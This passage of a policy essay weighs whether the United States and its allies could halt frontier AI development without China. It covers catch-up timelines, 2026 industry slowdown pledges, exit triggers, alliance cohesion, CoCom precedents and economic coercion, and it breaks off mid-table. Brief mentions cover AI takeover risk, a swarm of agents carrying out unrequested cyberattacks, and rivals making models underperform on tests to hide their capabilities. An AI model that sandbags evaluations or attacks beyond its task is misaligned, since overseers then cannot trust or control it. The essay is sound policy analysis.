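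Those longer delays depend on steady growth. Suppose the members stopped just short of AI that can take over most research, and the rival's methods improved five times as fast once it reached their level. With no new chips, the rival would then cover the remaining hundredfold in ten months instead of more than four years. The members would have about two years in which the rival seemed safely behind, then less than a year to react. Where the members stop therefore matters as much as the size of their lead, and stopping well before AI can take over most research would leave them more time afterwards.

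### Does stopping first hand over the lead?

The usual argument against stopping first is that only careful developers will stop. MIRI acknowledges this problem with its own treaty, saying that under partial adoption the most responsible developers slow down while reckless ones race ahead, which raises the chance of AI takeover, extinction or war. A company outside the halt would also keep the profits if it succeeded, but would not have to compensate anyone for a disaster that killed everyone.

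Amodei's version concerns power as well as safety. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead making its own systems safe. If the two sides were level, he saw no good options, because each would have to worry that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other would use it to dominate. By this reasoning, a government should spend only part of its lead, but a halt would use up all of it. A quarter of a six- to nine-month lead, the same share as in Amodei's example, is about two months, which is hardly enough time to negotiate a treaty.

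On this view, members would end the halt to protect their own security. As the rival caught up, defence ministries would see it gaining better tools for hacking, spying and designing weapons, and they would ask why their own country had agreed to stop. MIRI likewise warns that treaty members with large stocks of chips might abandon the agreement and join the race if they were not certain that they could stop an outsider's project. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the popular version of this argument against a much milder proposal, which suggests how fiercely critics would attack a halt.

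One good argument that members could hold back for longer is that a leader's progress speeds up its followers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. As a rough estimate from the table, if leaks account for the difference between threefold and twofold growth, stopping them would add 15 months to a 25-month catch-up time.

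China may also be less eager to overtake the members than feared. Rendall and colleagues, who do not think it is committed to racing yet, cite analysts who expect spying to make any country's lead short-lived. Astral Codex Ten describes China's 2025 strategy as "fast follow", which meant accepting models a year or two behind and trying to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. A country with that strategy has less to gain from continuing alone once the leader stops. But the strategy made sense because the leader was doing the expensive exploration, and the Chinese government might change its mind if it found itself in front.

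Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to work on alignment. He thinks a delay would have been less useful in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave. In an illustration by the AI Futures Project, the chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75% if developers race at full speed, and about 40% under careful regulation while the United States stays ahead of China.

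*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the usual assumption behind racing, that the first state to build a superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, is itself a reason not to race. If it is true, every other nuclear power has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds, since a superintelligence that could defeat all rivals could also defeat their nuclear deterrents. Such an advantage would also require the AI's abilities to grow extremely fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control. Even an obedient superintelligence would give whoever ran it enough power at home to endanger the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

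These arguments do not all support the same policy. If each state will stop only when it trusts the others to, as Katzke and Futerman think, the members need inspections and an early agreement with China, and stopping on their own provides neither. The AI Futures Project's example assumes the United States slows down only as far as it can without falling behind. Both arguments support restraint, but not giving up the whole lead before China has agreed to anything.

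Whether a halt by allies alone is worthwhile depends mostly on how much it matters who builds superintelligence first. People who think any superintelligence built soon would kill everyone should welcome even a 15-month delay, because the disaster would be just as bad whether China or America caused it. But if a careful American project would probably succeed and the main danger is a Chinese victory, the delay would make that danger worse. MIRI holds the first view but still wants China among the founders of the halt.

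Biological weapons are a partial precedent. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. A treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972, so stopping first did not prevent an agreement and may have helped. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States could accept the risk of stopping first because it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Members of a halt would have no obvious substitute for frontier AI if a rival's systems threatened their defences.

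### What the companies promised in September 2026

The companies that would have to stop have recently discussed their conditions for doing so. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of Amodei publishing his essay on Saturday 12 September. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning of the danger to humanity. Amodei cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

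Amodei set out three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately, whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because parts of such an agreement might break competition law. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

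Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the evaluators' access and said his company need not wait for legislation to work on safety. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote him as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". They also report that Elon Musk, of SpaceXAI, agreed that development had to slow down. But Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid, and Amodei makes the same reservation in his essay.

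Neither the evaluators nor the standards among democracies depended on China. According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei ranked possible agreements with Beijing by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next is a promise to test models for dangers before release, followed by a "speed limit" on AI that builds better versions of itself. The hardest is a broad slowdown or a pause. He thought each side would lose little strategic advantage under the speed limit and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles without removing either side's deterrent.

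The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry had rejected the essay by the Monday, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). A coalition that combined a halt with chip controls would probably get a similar reply, at least at first.

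In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. He proposes laws that would include speed limits on self-improvement, and wants to talk to China while keeping the export controls. On 6 December he wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He rated the chance of China joining as "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the freeze would have to be verifiable.

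The November and December statements are hard to fully reconcile, because a pause that included China would still delay the benefits he listed. Both rule out a halt that begins with the United States and its allies. None of the companies offered such a halt in September, and the chief executive who started the discussion now opposes one.

Even the weaker promises may not last. Huamani and Chan quote Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who warned that the evaluators' role would remain voluntary and under company control until the firms settled and published the details. Martin, a former Treasury official, wrote in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, three days after the announcements, that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. By November, Amodei could report that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a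 White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry. These steps are progress on inspection, but they do not limit how capable any model may become.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

The catch-up formula shows why a leader might prefer a speed limit to a full halt. If members slow from sixfold to threefold growth while the rival continues at sixfold, the rival gains on them only twofold a year. A tenfold lead would then last 40 months, instead of 15 under a full halt. If members also cut off the rival's chips and its growth fell to threefold, it would never catch up, though in practice Huawei's chips would let it close the gap slowly.

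The drawback is that everyone keeps moving towards superintelligence. At threefold annual growth, the members in the earlier illustration would cover the remaining hundredfold increase in 4.2 years instead of 2.6. People who think more time makes superintelligence safe enough will find the extra 19 months or so worthwhile, but those who think nobody knows how to make it safe will see only a delay.

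The AI Futures Project suggests several ways to enforce a slowdown at home. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Or they might be allowed to use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This second rule would slow progress most if AI greatly sped up research, so people who doubt the speed-up would have little reason to object. The group's simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers. It calls this a stopgap and points out that companies could stockpile training data during the pause to use afterward.

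### Deadlines, triggers and readiness to resume

A coalition that halted would need a rule for what happens if the rival keeps going. The simplest is a time limit. A parliament that would never accept an open-ended ban might accept two years, and the members could renew the halt if talks with China were going well. But the rival would know how long it had to wait. If it needed 25 months to catch up and refused every offer, it would have almost caught up when a two-year halt expired. Members' companies would also spend the last months preparing to resume at full speed, so development might be faster after the halt than before it.

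An exit trigger ties the end of the halt to what the rival does. Members might agree to resume if an outsider's model came within a set distance of their own, or if inspectors or spies found a training run above a set size. If members needed three months to detect the rival's progress and six months to restart their own training, they would have to act nine months before the rival drew level. With the tenfold lead, the halt would then last about six months if the rival grew sixfold a year, 16 months if it grew threefold and 31 months if it only doubled. With a lead of six to nine months and no cut in chips, members would have to act on the first day.

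Triggers also give people reasons to cheat. The rival would want to hide its best models or make them do badly on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often detect this at American companies, for example by giving a model extra training and seeing whether its scores jump, but auditors would need access that a rival would not give them. Members' companies and generals would have reason to read every ambiguous result as proof that the rival was close. An independent panel could judge the evidence, though governments would be unlikely to let it overrule their intelligence services.

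Naval powers tried a trigger of this kind in 1936. After Japan walked out of the talks, Britain, the United States and France agreed to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The treaty let them use 16-inch guns if Japan did not accept the 14-inch limit by April 1937, and Japan did not. In 1938 Japan refused to say what it was building, and the members raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. The clauses worked as written and kept the three members together, but they did nothing to restrain Japan. The members had to guess the size of Japan's new battleships and underestimated it; the ships were larger than even the raised limit allowed.

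The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States set a limit on risk that it could keep to without Chinese help, then tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China accelerated. This would give China something to gain by slowing down, which a trigger that only allowed exit would not. Members of a halt could offer less in this way, because they would already have stopped and could not tighten their limits much further. They could instead offer a cooperative rival chips or a say in the rules.

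Any trigger is useless if the members cannot restart. They would need working chips, trained staff and up-to-date plans. Chips would be the easiest to maintain, since members would keep using them to run existing models. Keeping staff would be harder, because good researchers dislike waiting and some might move abroad. Keeping plans up to date would conflict with the halt. A rival that caught up without new chips would have found better training methods. If the members learned those methods, their much larger stock of chips would let them regain the lead almost at once. But MIRI's draft treaty restricts research into more efficient training, so members that obeyed it would be slow to recognise such methods and slower to use them.

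The nuclear test moratorium shows that a pause can leave the less prepared side behind when it ends. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, without inspections, while they negotiated a ban. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, citing the French tests as one reason, and exploded dozens of bombs within about two months, including the largest ever. It had evidently been preparing for some time. The United States managed small underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a full series in the atmosphere. President Kennedy complained that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for a test that might never happen. When he sought the Senate's approval for a partial test ban in 1963, he had to promise to keep the laboratories strong and ready to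 resume testing.

That promise helped to win the votes, but to a suspicious rival, readiness to resume looks much like preparation to cheat. Members could ease the suspicion by letting a non-member's inspectors watch the idle training teams and the stored data. Readiness also makes the threat to restart more believable, and that threat might persuade the rival to sign, as the earlier example of the joining condition showed.

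MIRI's draft treaty would prevent a sudden restart by requiring departing states to disable their large chip clusters first. If an outsider's progress made the training limits unsafe, the treaty's technical body could instead tighten them at once, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the Council objected. Both rules suit a treaty that already includes China. In an allied halt without China, the tighter limits would bind only the members, and a member that saw China catching up could not leave without disabling the hardware it would need to respond.

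## Would the allies stay together?

A halt would buy time only if all its members held back, and the firms that give the coalition its leverage are spread over half a dozen countries. Some members might free-ride, leaving others to pay for inspections and give up sales. A member might also cheat by secretly moving forbidden research or chips to a country outside the halt. Even governments that kept their promises might want different things from the coalition.

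The allies would probably argue little about the cost of inspections. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so it would bear most of the cost if each member paid to inspect its own sites. Losses from halted sales would be harder to share, because a customer that one member turns away can go to another. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines to China and Japan did not, the Japanese firm Nikon, which makes an older type, would get some of the orders.

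The United States risked losing business to its allies in October 2022, when it restricted sales of chipmaking tools to China months before Japan and the Netherlands did. China's share of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, then rose from about a quarter to more than 40%. But it also passed 40% at the American firm Applied Materials, because Chinese factories were stocking up on every tool they could still buy. The figures therefore don't show how much business Japanese firms took from American ones.

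Hungary's oil imports are a clearer case of free-riding. In 2022 the European Union banned most Russian crude but let Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, which could have vetoed the ban, keep importing it by pipeline. Russia's share of Hungary's crude imports rose from 61% before the war to 86% by 2024. Hungary bought more of the discounted oil while its neighbours paid for alternatives. A chip coalition that needed every member's consent would face similar requests for exemptions, perhaps from a country with one large factory in China.

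### Moving the work abroad

A government that wanted to cheat would find it hard to hide a frontier training run at home, so it might use a friendly country outside the halt. If it shipped out 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, they would fill 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes, roughly one lorry load. At 10^15 operations per second each, the chips would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days, but would need 27 years for the 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP run used as an example earlier. One lorry load is therefore enough to break the rules but not to build a frontier model with present methods. The chips would be more dangerous if used to research better methods, which takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model.

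Inspectors can't track the knowledge a researcher takes abroad the way they can count missing chips. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company, and returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs that became the basis of Pakistan's bomb programme. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, went to Samsung and in 2017 became co-chief executive of China's SMIC. SMIC was making 14-nanometre chips by 2019 and something close to 7-nanometre chips by 2022. Liang can't have done this alone, but SMIC was stuck well behind that level when he arrived.

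An allied halt might push many such people out at once. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. If China stayed outside the halt, it would be the obvious place for many of these researchers to continue the banned work, and some of them would be returning home.

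Researchers do not always leave when a government restricts their field. In 2001, while President Bush was deciding how far to limit federal money for embryonic stem cell research, Roger Pedersen, a leading scientist in San Francisco, moved to Cambridge, England, but most of the field stayed. Scientists could still do the work with private money, and in 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on it. A superintelligence halt would make the research itself illegal, so researchers would probably have a stronger reason to move abroad.

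Members could forbid their citizens to do banned work anywhere. The United States did something similar in October 2022, when it required Americans to get a licence before helping China make advanced chips. Within days ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Those employees complied because they wanted to keep their citizenship and stay out of prison. A Chinese citizen who left a laboratory in California for one in Shanghai would have much less to fear from American law.

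### What each ally would lose

Dutch losses would come mainly through ASML. Its sales to China were about €10 billion in 2024, or 36% of its total, and many of those machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. A strict halt would end those sales and also reduce orders from TSMC and Samsung, which buy the most advanced machines partly to make AI chips. Washington has asked the Dutch government for more after each concession. The Dutch agreed in 2023 to require licences for exports of some ASML machines, and by January 2024 they had withdrawn part of an existing licence after American pressure.

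Japan would lose sales of tools and specialist chemicals, and its carmakers depend on Chinese minerals. Japanese leaders also have reason to fear that the United States and China would make a deal without them. In July 1971 President Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing, and the Japanese government learned of it only minutes before the announcement. MIRI's draft treaty would leave the main decisions to the United States and China, so by joining it Japan would permanently accept that arrangement.

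South Korea's problem is partly that its chipmakers have large factories in China. Samsung makes roughly 40% of its flash storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its main memory chips in Wuxi. Both need American tools to keep those factories up to date. In August 2025 the United States said it would end their open-ended permission to import the tools, and it later replaced that permission with approval one year at a time. South Korea would be giving a coalition its best source of leverage, high-bandwidth memory, while the United States could block upgrades to Korean companies' factories.

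Taiwan's worry is military. Its leaders hope that other countries will be more willing to defend the island because they need TSMC's chips, and a halt would reduce demand for the most advanced ones. More than half of TSMC's revenue comes from high-performance computing, which includes AI. American officials have also pressed TSMC to move production. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed that the United States make half of the chips it had been getting from Taiwan, and Taipei refused. Since the halt is meant to include China eventually, Taiwan could also reasonably fear that its status would come up in the negotiations.

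The EU has few frontier developers to stop, but it may still be hard to recruit. A halt would freeze the American lead, and European governments would go on buying the best models from companies under American law. They are already uneasy about this dependence. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France called an American supply-chain pact an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Global Times has an obvious interest in repeating the phrase, but it fits France's long campaign for technological independence.

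Britain sells little of the hardware and would mainly lose research jobs, above all at Google DeepMind in London. It depends on the United States in a different way, leasing the missiles for its nuclear submarines from the American stockpile and sharing intelligence every day. In December 2025 Washington suspended a three-month-old technology agreement with Britain because of unrelated trade disputes. A British government could hardly assume Washington would keep the terms of a halt separate from disputes about food standards or taxes on technology companies.

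The Gulf states have invested heavily in becoming places where the world runs its AI. They could keep some of that business under a halt, because existing models would still need data centres, but they would have to give up plans for frontier models of their own. Their supply of chips depends on American licences. If the founders left them out of the coalition, they would be among the best places to move forbidden work, because they already have money, cheap power and large clusters. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but not Saudi Arabia, as members of Pax Silica, the American pact.

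### The coalition that exists to build AI

That pact, Pax Silica, is the nearest thing to the coalition a halt would need, but its members want to build AI faster. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore signed its first declaration in December 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The pact aims to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centres AI needs. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs it, told the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, that "we will win the AI race".

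Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan in the group by the second summit, in June 2026. The Netherlands was one of the new members. According to IANS (2026), in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, the United States offered $50 million in aid, a platform called Pax Pass to speed AI goods across borders, and a training programme with Stanford University. These inducements are small, but the pact requires very little of its members. It is not legally binding, and Bean reports complaints that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing important countries such as Canada.

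At the same summit, 35 countries and regions signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in which they support "pro-innovation regulation", plan new data centres and hope to export their AI technology together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a choice of pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A halt would require many of the same governments to restrict what they have just promised to promote. They could change their minds because the statement isn't binding, but that also shows that their signatures would count for little in a halt.

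In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling the 35 signatories that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. An official said that countries would be excluded if they also joined China's rival group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which Xi launched in July, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Reuters could not find out when Washington meant to send the letter, or whether it would change the wording first.

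Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, was the only country known to have joined both groups. It wants technology from both superpowers and a say in the rules, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October. On 9 November, *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described its ties with both. The United States has not publicly expelled it. This is a weak test, because Kazakhstan would lose only some investment opportunities if it were excluded. But a coalition seeking a halt would probably deal with many governments like this one, and they would try to stay on good terms with both sides unless the coalition had more to withhold.

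Washington then tried for a firmer agreement. On 15 November the State Department announced that ten countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to protect sensitive technologies, including the knowledge and tools needed to make them, and critical infrastructure such as ports and power systems. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes plans for five working groups and for coordination against economic coercion. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) mentions efforts against unauthorised transfers. A halt would also need such efforts, particularly from Singapore and the Emirates.

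The signatories of the AI supply-chain declaration did not agree on a common list of controlled goods or binding limits on exports to China, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) ("The US and nine countries sign AI supply-chain declaration; EU prepares to follow"). Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that European governments had objected to vague definitions, the American use of "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate. They were objecting to a text with no binding duties, and a treaty with inspectors and a training limit would surely raise stronger objections.

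Voters may object as well. The Philippines has agreed to host a large industrial hub under Pax Silica, and Maxwell reports that more than 70 organizations there have formed a network against it. They fear the hub will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

Six days before the San Francisco announcement, a different group of governments signed a text much closer in spirit to a halt. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names loss of control as a risk and calls for common evaluations and incident reports. It sets no limit on what anyone may train, but developers that signed promised to have ways of shutting a model down, even during training. Nine governments and nine companies signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the United States did not.

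The table shows who had signed what by 16 November 2026.

| Government | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Founder | Signed | Not signed |
| Japan | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| South Korea | Founder | Signed | Not signed |
| Netherlands | Joined by June 2026 | Expected to sign | Signed |
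| European Union | Commission signed in June 2026 | Commission expected to sign | Not signed as a body; France, Finland and the Netherlands signed |
| Taiwan | Participant | Not signed | Not signed |
| UAE and Qatar | Members | Signed | Not signed |

Japan and Britain signed everything, and the Dutch looked likely to. Britain's signature in Paris is a small sign of independence from the United States, because it had joined the Americans in refusing to sign at the previous Paris summit, in February 2025. These three governments might be the easiest to bring into a halt, provided Washington wanted one too.

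### How CoCom held together

The United States and its allies have run one long campaign to keep technology from a rival. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to limit what the Soviet bloc could buy. It eventually had 17 members. It had no treaty, its members made every decision unanimously, and each enforced the controls through its own laws. A member that wanted to sell a controlled item could ask the others for an exception. By the late 1970s the United States was asking for more exceptions than any other member.

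CoCom's members disagreed most when they had different trade to lose. During the Korean War they agreed to restrict sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the trade, partly for Hong Kong, and in 1957 it dropped the extra restrictions over American objections. Most of the others followed, and CoCom carried on with a shorter list of restricted goods for China.

In June 1982 the United States tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by extending its export ban to European companies that used American designs. The British, French and Italian governments told their companies to honour their contracts, and President Reagan withdrew the measure in November. These allies depended on American troops for their defence, so their refusal is good evidence that allies can refuse the United States if enough of them do so together.

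Secret cheating did more damage. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the controllers. The export papers described a much simpler model. The actual machines could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter and harder for Western navies to find.

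An employee of the trading company that had arranged the sale reported it to CoCom in December 1985. Japanese officials asked Toshiba Machine about it, accepted its denial and closed the matter. American officials kept pressing, and the case became public in March 1987, more than four years after the first delivery. Norwegian police then found that firms in other CoCom countries, including France, had made similar sales.

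Japan gave two Toshiba Machine employees suspended prison sentences, fined the company 2 million yen (about $14,000) and stopped it exporting to communist countries for a year. The parent company's chairman and president both resigned. The US Congress went further, and in 1988 it barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years. Japan raised its maximum penalties and hired more inspectors.

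Experts still disagree about how much harm the sale did, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. The four-year delay in discovering the sale is more worrying for a halt. Even in the slowest case worked out earlier, a rival would need only 40 months to close a tenfold gap, so a breach that stayed hidden for four years would be found too late. Modern chip registries should catch a missing shipment sooner. But Toshiba Machine got past a paper check with false documents, and it took a whistleblower to expose the sale.

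CoCom lasted 44 years, until 1994, which shows that an alliance can restrict a rival for a long time despite leaks and quarrels. But its members had an easier task than members of a halt would. They gave up some sales to an enemy that had nuclear missiles pointed at them, and they kept developing the same technology themselves. Members of a halt would have to stop their own frontier work too, because of a danger their voters could not see.

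### Pressure from Beijing and from Washington

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets inside electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In September 2010, after Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler near disputed islands, shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. Japan released the captain before shipments resumed. It then invested in an Australian mine and recycling, which cut its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. Allies in a halt would need to reduce their dependence faster than that.

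In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products if Chinese rare earths made up even 0.1% of their value. It would decide case by case on exports for advanced chips. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed to a truce, in which China suspended the new rules for a year and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. If China can use rare earths to make the United States back down, the smaller members of a coalition have good reason to worry.

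When China puts pressure on one small country, it can also alarm the industries of that country's larger neighbours, as it did with the Netherlands in October 2025. The Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production to China. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, which finishes most of the company's chips. The chips are cheap and simple, but every car contains hundreds of them, and carmakers in Europe and Japan soon warned of stoppages. The Dutch government suspended its control order in November.

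South Korea's experience was slower and more expensive. After it agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, China stopped group tours and closed dozens of stores owned by Lotte, the company that had provided the land. Chinese visitor numbers fell by almost half in 2017, and a Korean research institute estimated that year's losses at about 0.5% of GDP. South Korea kept the system but promised China it would not add more. The United States did not compensate South Korea for the losses.

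A coalition of middle powers would have to expect the same from Washington. In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, voted 63 to 16 for a plan to charge ships for carbon emissions. Before the final vote planned for October, American officials threatened countries that supported the plan with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on the officials who backed it. Members then voted 57 to 49 to put off the decision for a year. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained, while the rest of the EU voted to go ahead.

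Other things may have changed some votes, including Saudi lobbying and doubts about the cost. Still, a majority of almost four to one disappeared in six months. The middle-powers treaty described earlier would require far more of its members, including sanctions on the United States. Its supporters could answer that governments will endure more to prevent extinction than to make shipping cleaner, but that is true only of governments that believe the danger is real.

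### What could hold members in

One way to discourage allies from leaving is to penalize departure. MIRI's draft would require a departing state to disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. This penalty would affect allies very unevenly, since Britain has few large clusters to lose, while Taiwan would have to dismantle the industry its economy depends on.

The United States is the member whose departure would matter most, and it has left agreements before, including the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the Paris climate agreement twice. The allies could in theory punish it by withholding lithography machines, memory and TSMC's chips, but most of them rely on American protection. The pipeline dispute suggests that they would have to act together and would find it easier to refuse an American demand than to impose a penalty.

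Penalties on companies have a better record, as the Toshiba case suggests. A coalition could announce in advance that any firm that moved forbidden work abroad would lose access to every member's market. This threat would not deter small laboratories with no sales to lose.

Sharing costs seems the most promising way to handle the allies' differing interests, and it need not be very expensive. ASML's gross profit is about half its sales, so replacing the profit on its Chinese business at the 2024 level would take roughly €5 billion a year. A rich coalition could afford that, but its members would have to agree on who pays, and every other supplier would ask for the same compensation. Nobody can calculate in advance what a Chinese ban on rare earths would cost. To prepare for one, members would need shared stockpiles, which would take years to build.

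The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the whole bloc answer economic threats against one member with tariffs or limits on access to its market. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs because they opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. France wanted to use the instrument, but other governments preferred to negotiate, and Trump dropped the threat within days. A law like this could deter outsiders if they expected the members to use it, but so far the members have been reluctant.

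Access to computing power could win over allies that feel left behind. The coalition might let British, Dutch or Emirati scientists use American clusters for medicine, weather forecasting and other permitted work. Renting out the clusters would be safer than giving away chips, because the coalition could cut off a member that cheated. But the allies would then depend on the United States for access. Placing some of the shared clusters in Europe, Japan and the Gulf would ease that concern and make it harder for Washington to leave the coalition, although each host could then seize the clusters on its territory.

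The obvious remedy for researchers is to pay them to do something else. In the early 1990s Western governments feared that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would go to work for Iran or North Korea. The United States, the EU, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid tens of thousands of them for civilian projects. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and that those who had received Western grants were less likely to. The survey measured what people said, not what they did, but it is the best evidence that such programmes work.

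If 10,000 AI researchers had to change their work, paying each $500,000 a year would cost $5 billion a year, less than the price of one very large data centre. Some would be glad to move to alignment or medical research. But the most sought-after earn many times that salary, and a non-member government could match any offer for the few dozen people it wanted most. The Russian scientists mainly needed an income, whereas someone who left an American laboratory for Shanghai during a halt might want to finish the project, and a grant for safer work would not replace that.

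## Would pressure to join speed up rivals' programmes?

Holding the allies together would achieve little if the coalition's pressure drove China to speed up its programme. If the founders cut China off from chips, customers and banks, Beijing might decide never to depend on them again.

### How pressure can work both ways

Cutting off foreign supplies gives a rival's own suppliers customers they could not have won. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese firm needs 10 billion yuan to develop a memory chip and would make 2,000 yuan on each one, in a market of 10 million. While Korean chips are on sale, the firm might win a fifth of the market and earn 4 billion yuan, too little to cover development. If the coalition stops the Korean sales, the firm can sell all 10 million chips and earn 20 billion. Its customers get a worse chip, but the firm gains the money and experience to improve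 the next one.

The economist Réka Juhász found that Napoleon's blockade of British trade helped mechanised cotton spinning grow in France. The blockade raised the cost of trading with Britain much more in some French regions than in others. The regions better protected from British competition installed more spinning machines and were still ahead after the war. But French firms already had access to the machines, while nobody in China can yet buy or build an equivalent of ASML's best lithography machine.

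A government that feels besieged also finds it easier to fund chip factories. If it thinks the coalition means to shut it out for good, it may see no point in waiting, because it expects its position to get worse. It will probably hide more of its work too, so the coalition would know less about how close the government was to superintelligence.

To do all this, the rival would have to accept slower, scarcer chips and lose partners, including some that the rules don't cover. Matteo Crosignani and three other economists found that American suppliers affected by export controls on Chinese firms became more likely to drop Chinese customers in general, not only the targeted ones. The suppliers also lost about $130 billion in combined market value.

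In the earlier catch-up calculation, an unhindered rival grew sixfold a year by doubling its computing power and improving its methods threefold. If a cut-off left it with only Huawei's output, its computing power would grow about 1.4-fold a year, so its methods would have to improve 4.2-fold to keep up the same pace. That means progress in methods about 30% faster than before. A frightened government might manage this for a while, though its researchers would have fewer chips for the experiments that better methods require.

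The two effects also come at different times. Chip deliveries stop within weeks, while a new memory factory takes years to build. Pressure could therefore slow a rival for the first few years and leave it stronger afterwards, which is a drawback if the halt has to last decades.

### What happened in China after October 2022

The closest real case is the American ban, begun in October 2022, on selling China the best AI chips and the tools to make them. The table compares the industry association SEMI's figures for spending on chipmaking equipment with the sales of Naura, China's largest maker of such equipment.

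| Year | China's spending on chip equipment | Rest of the world | Naura's revenue | Naura's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
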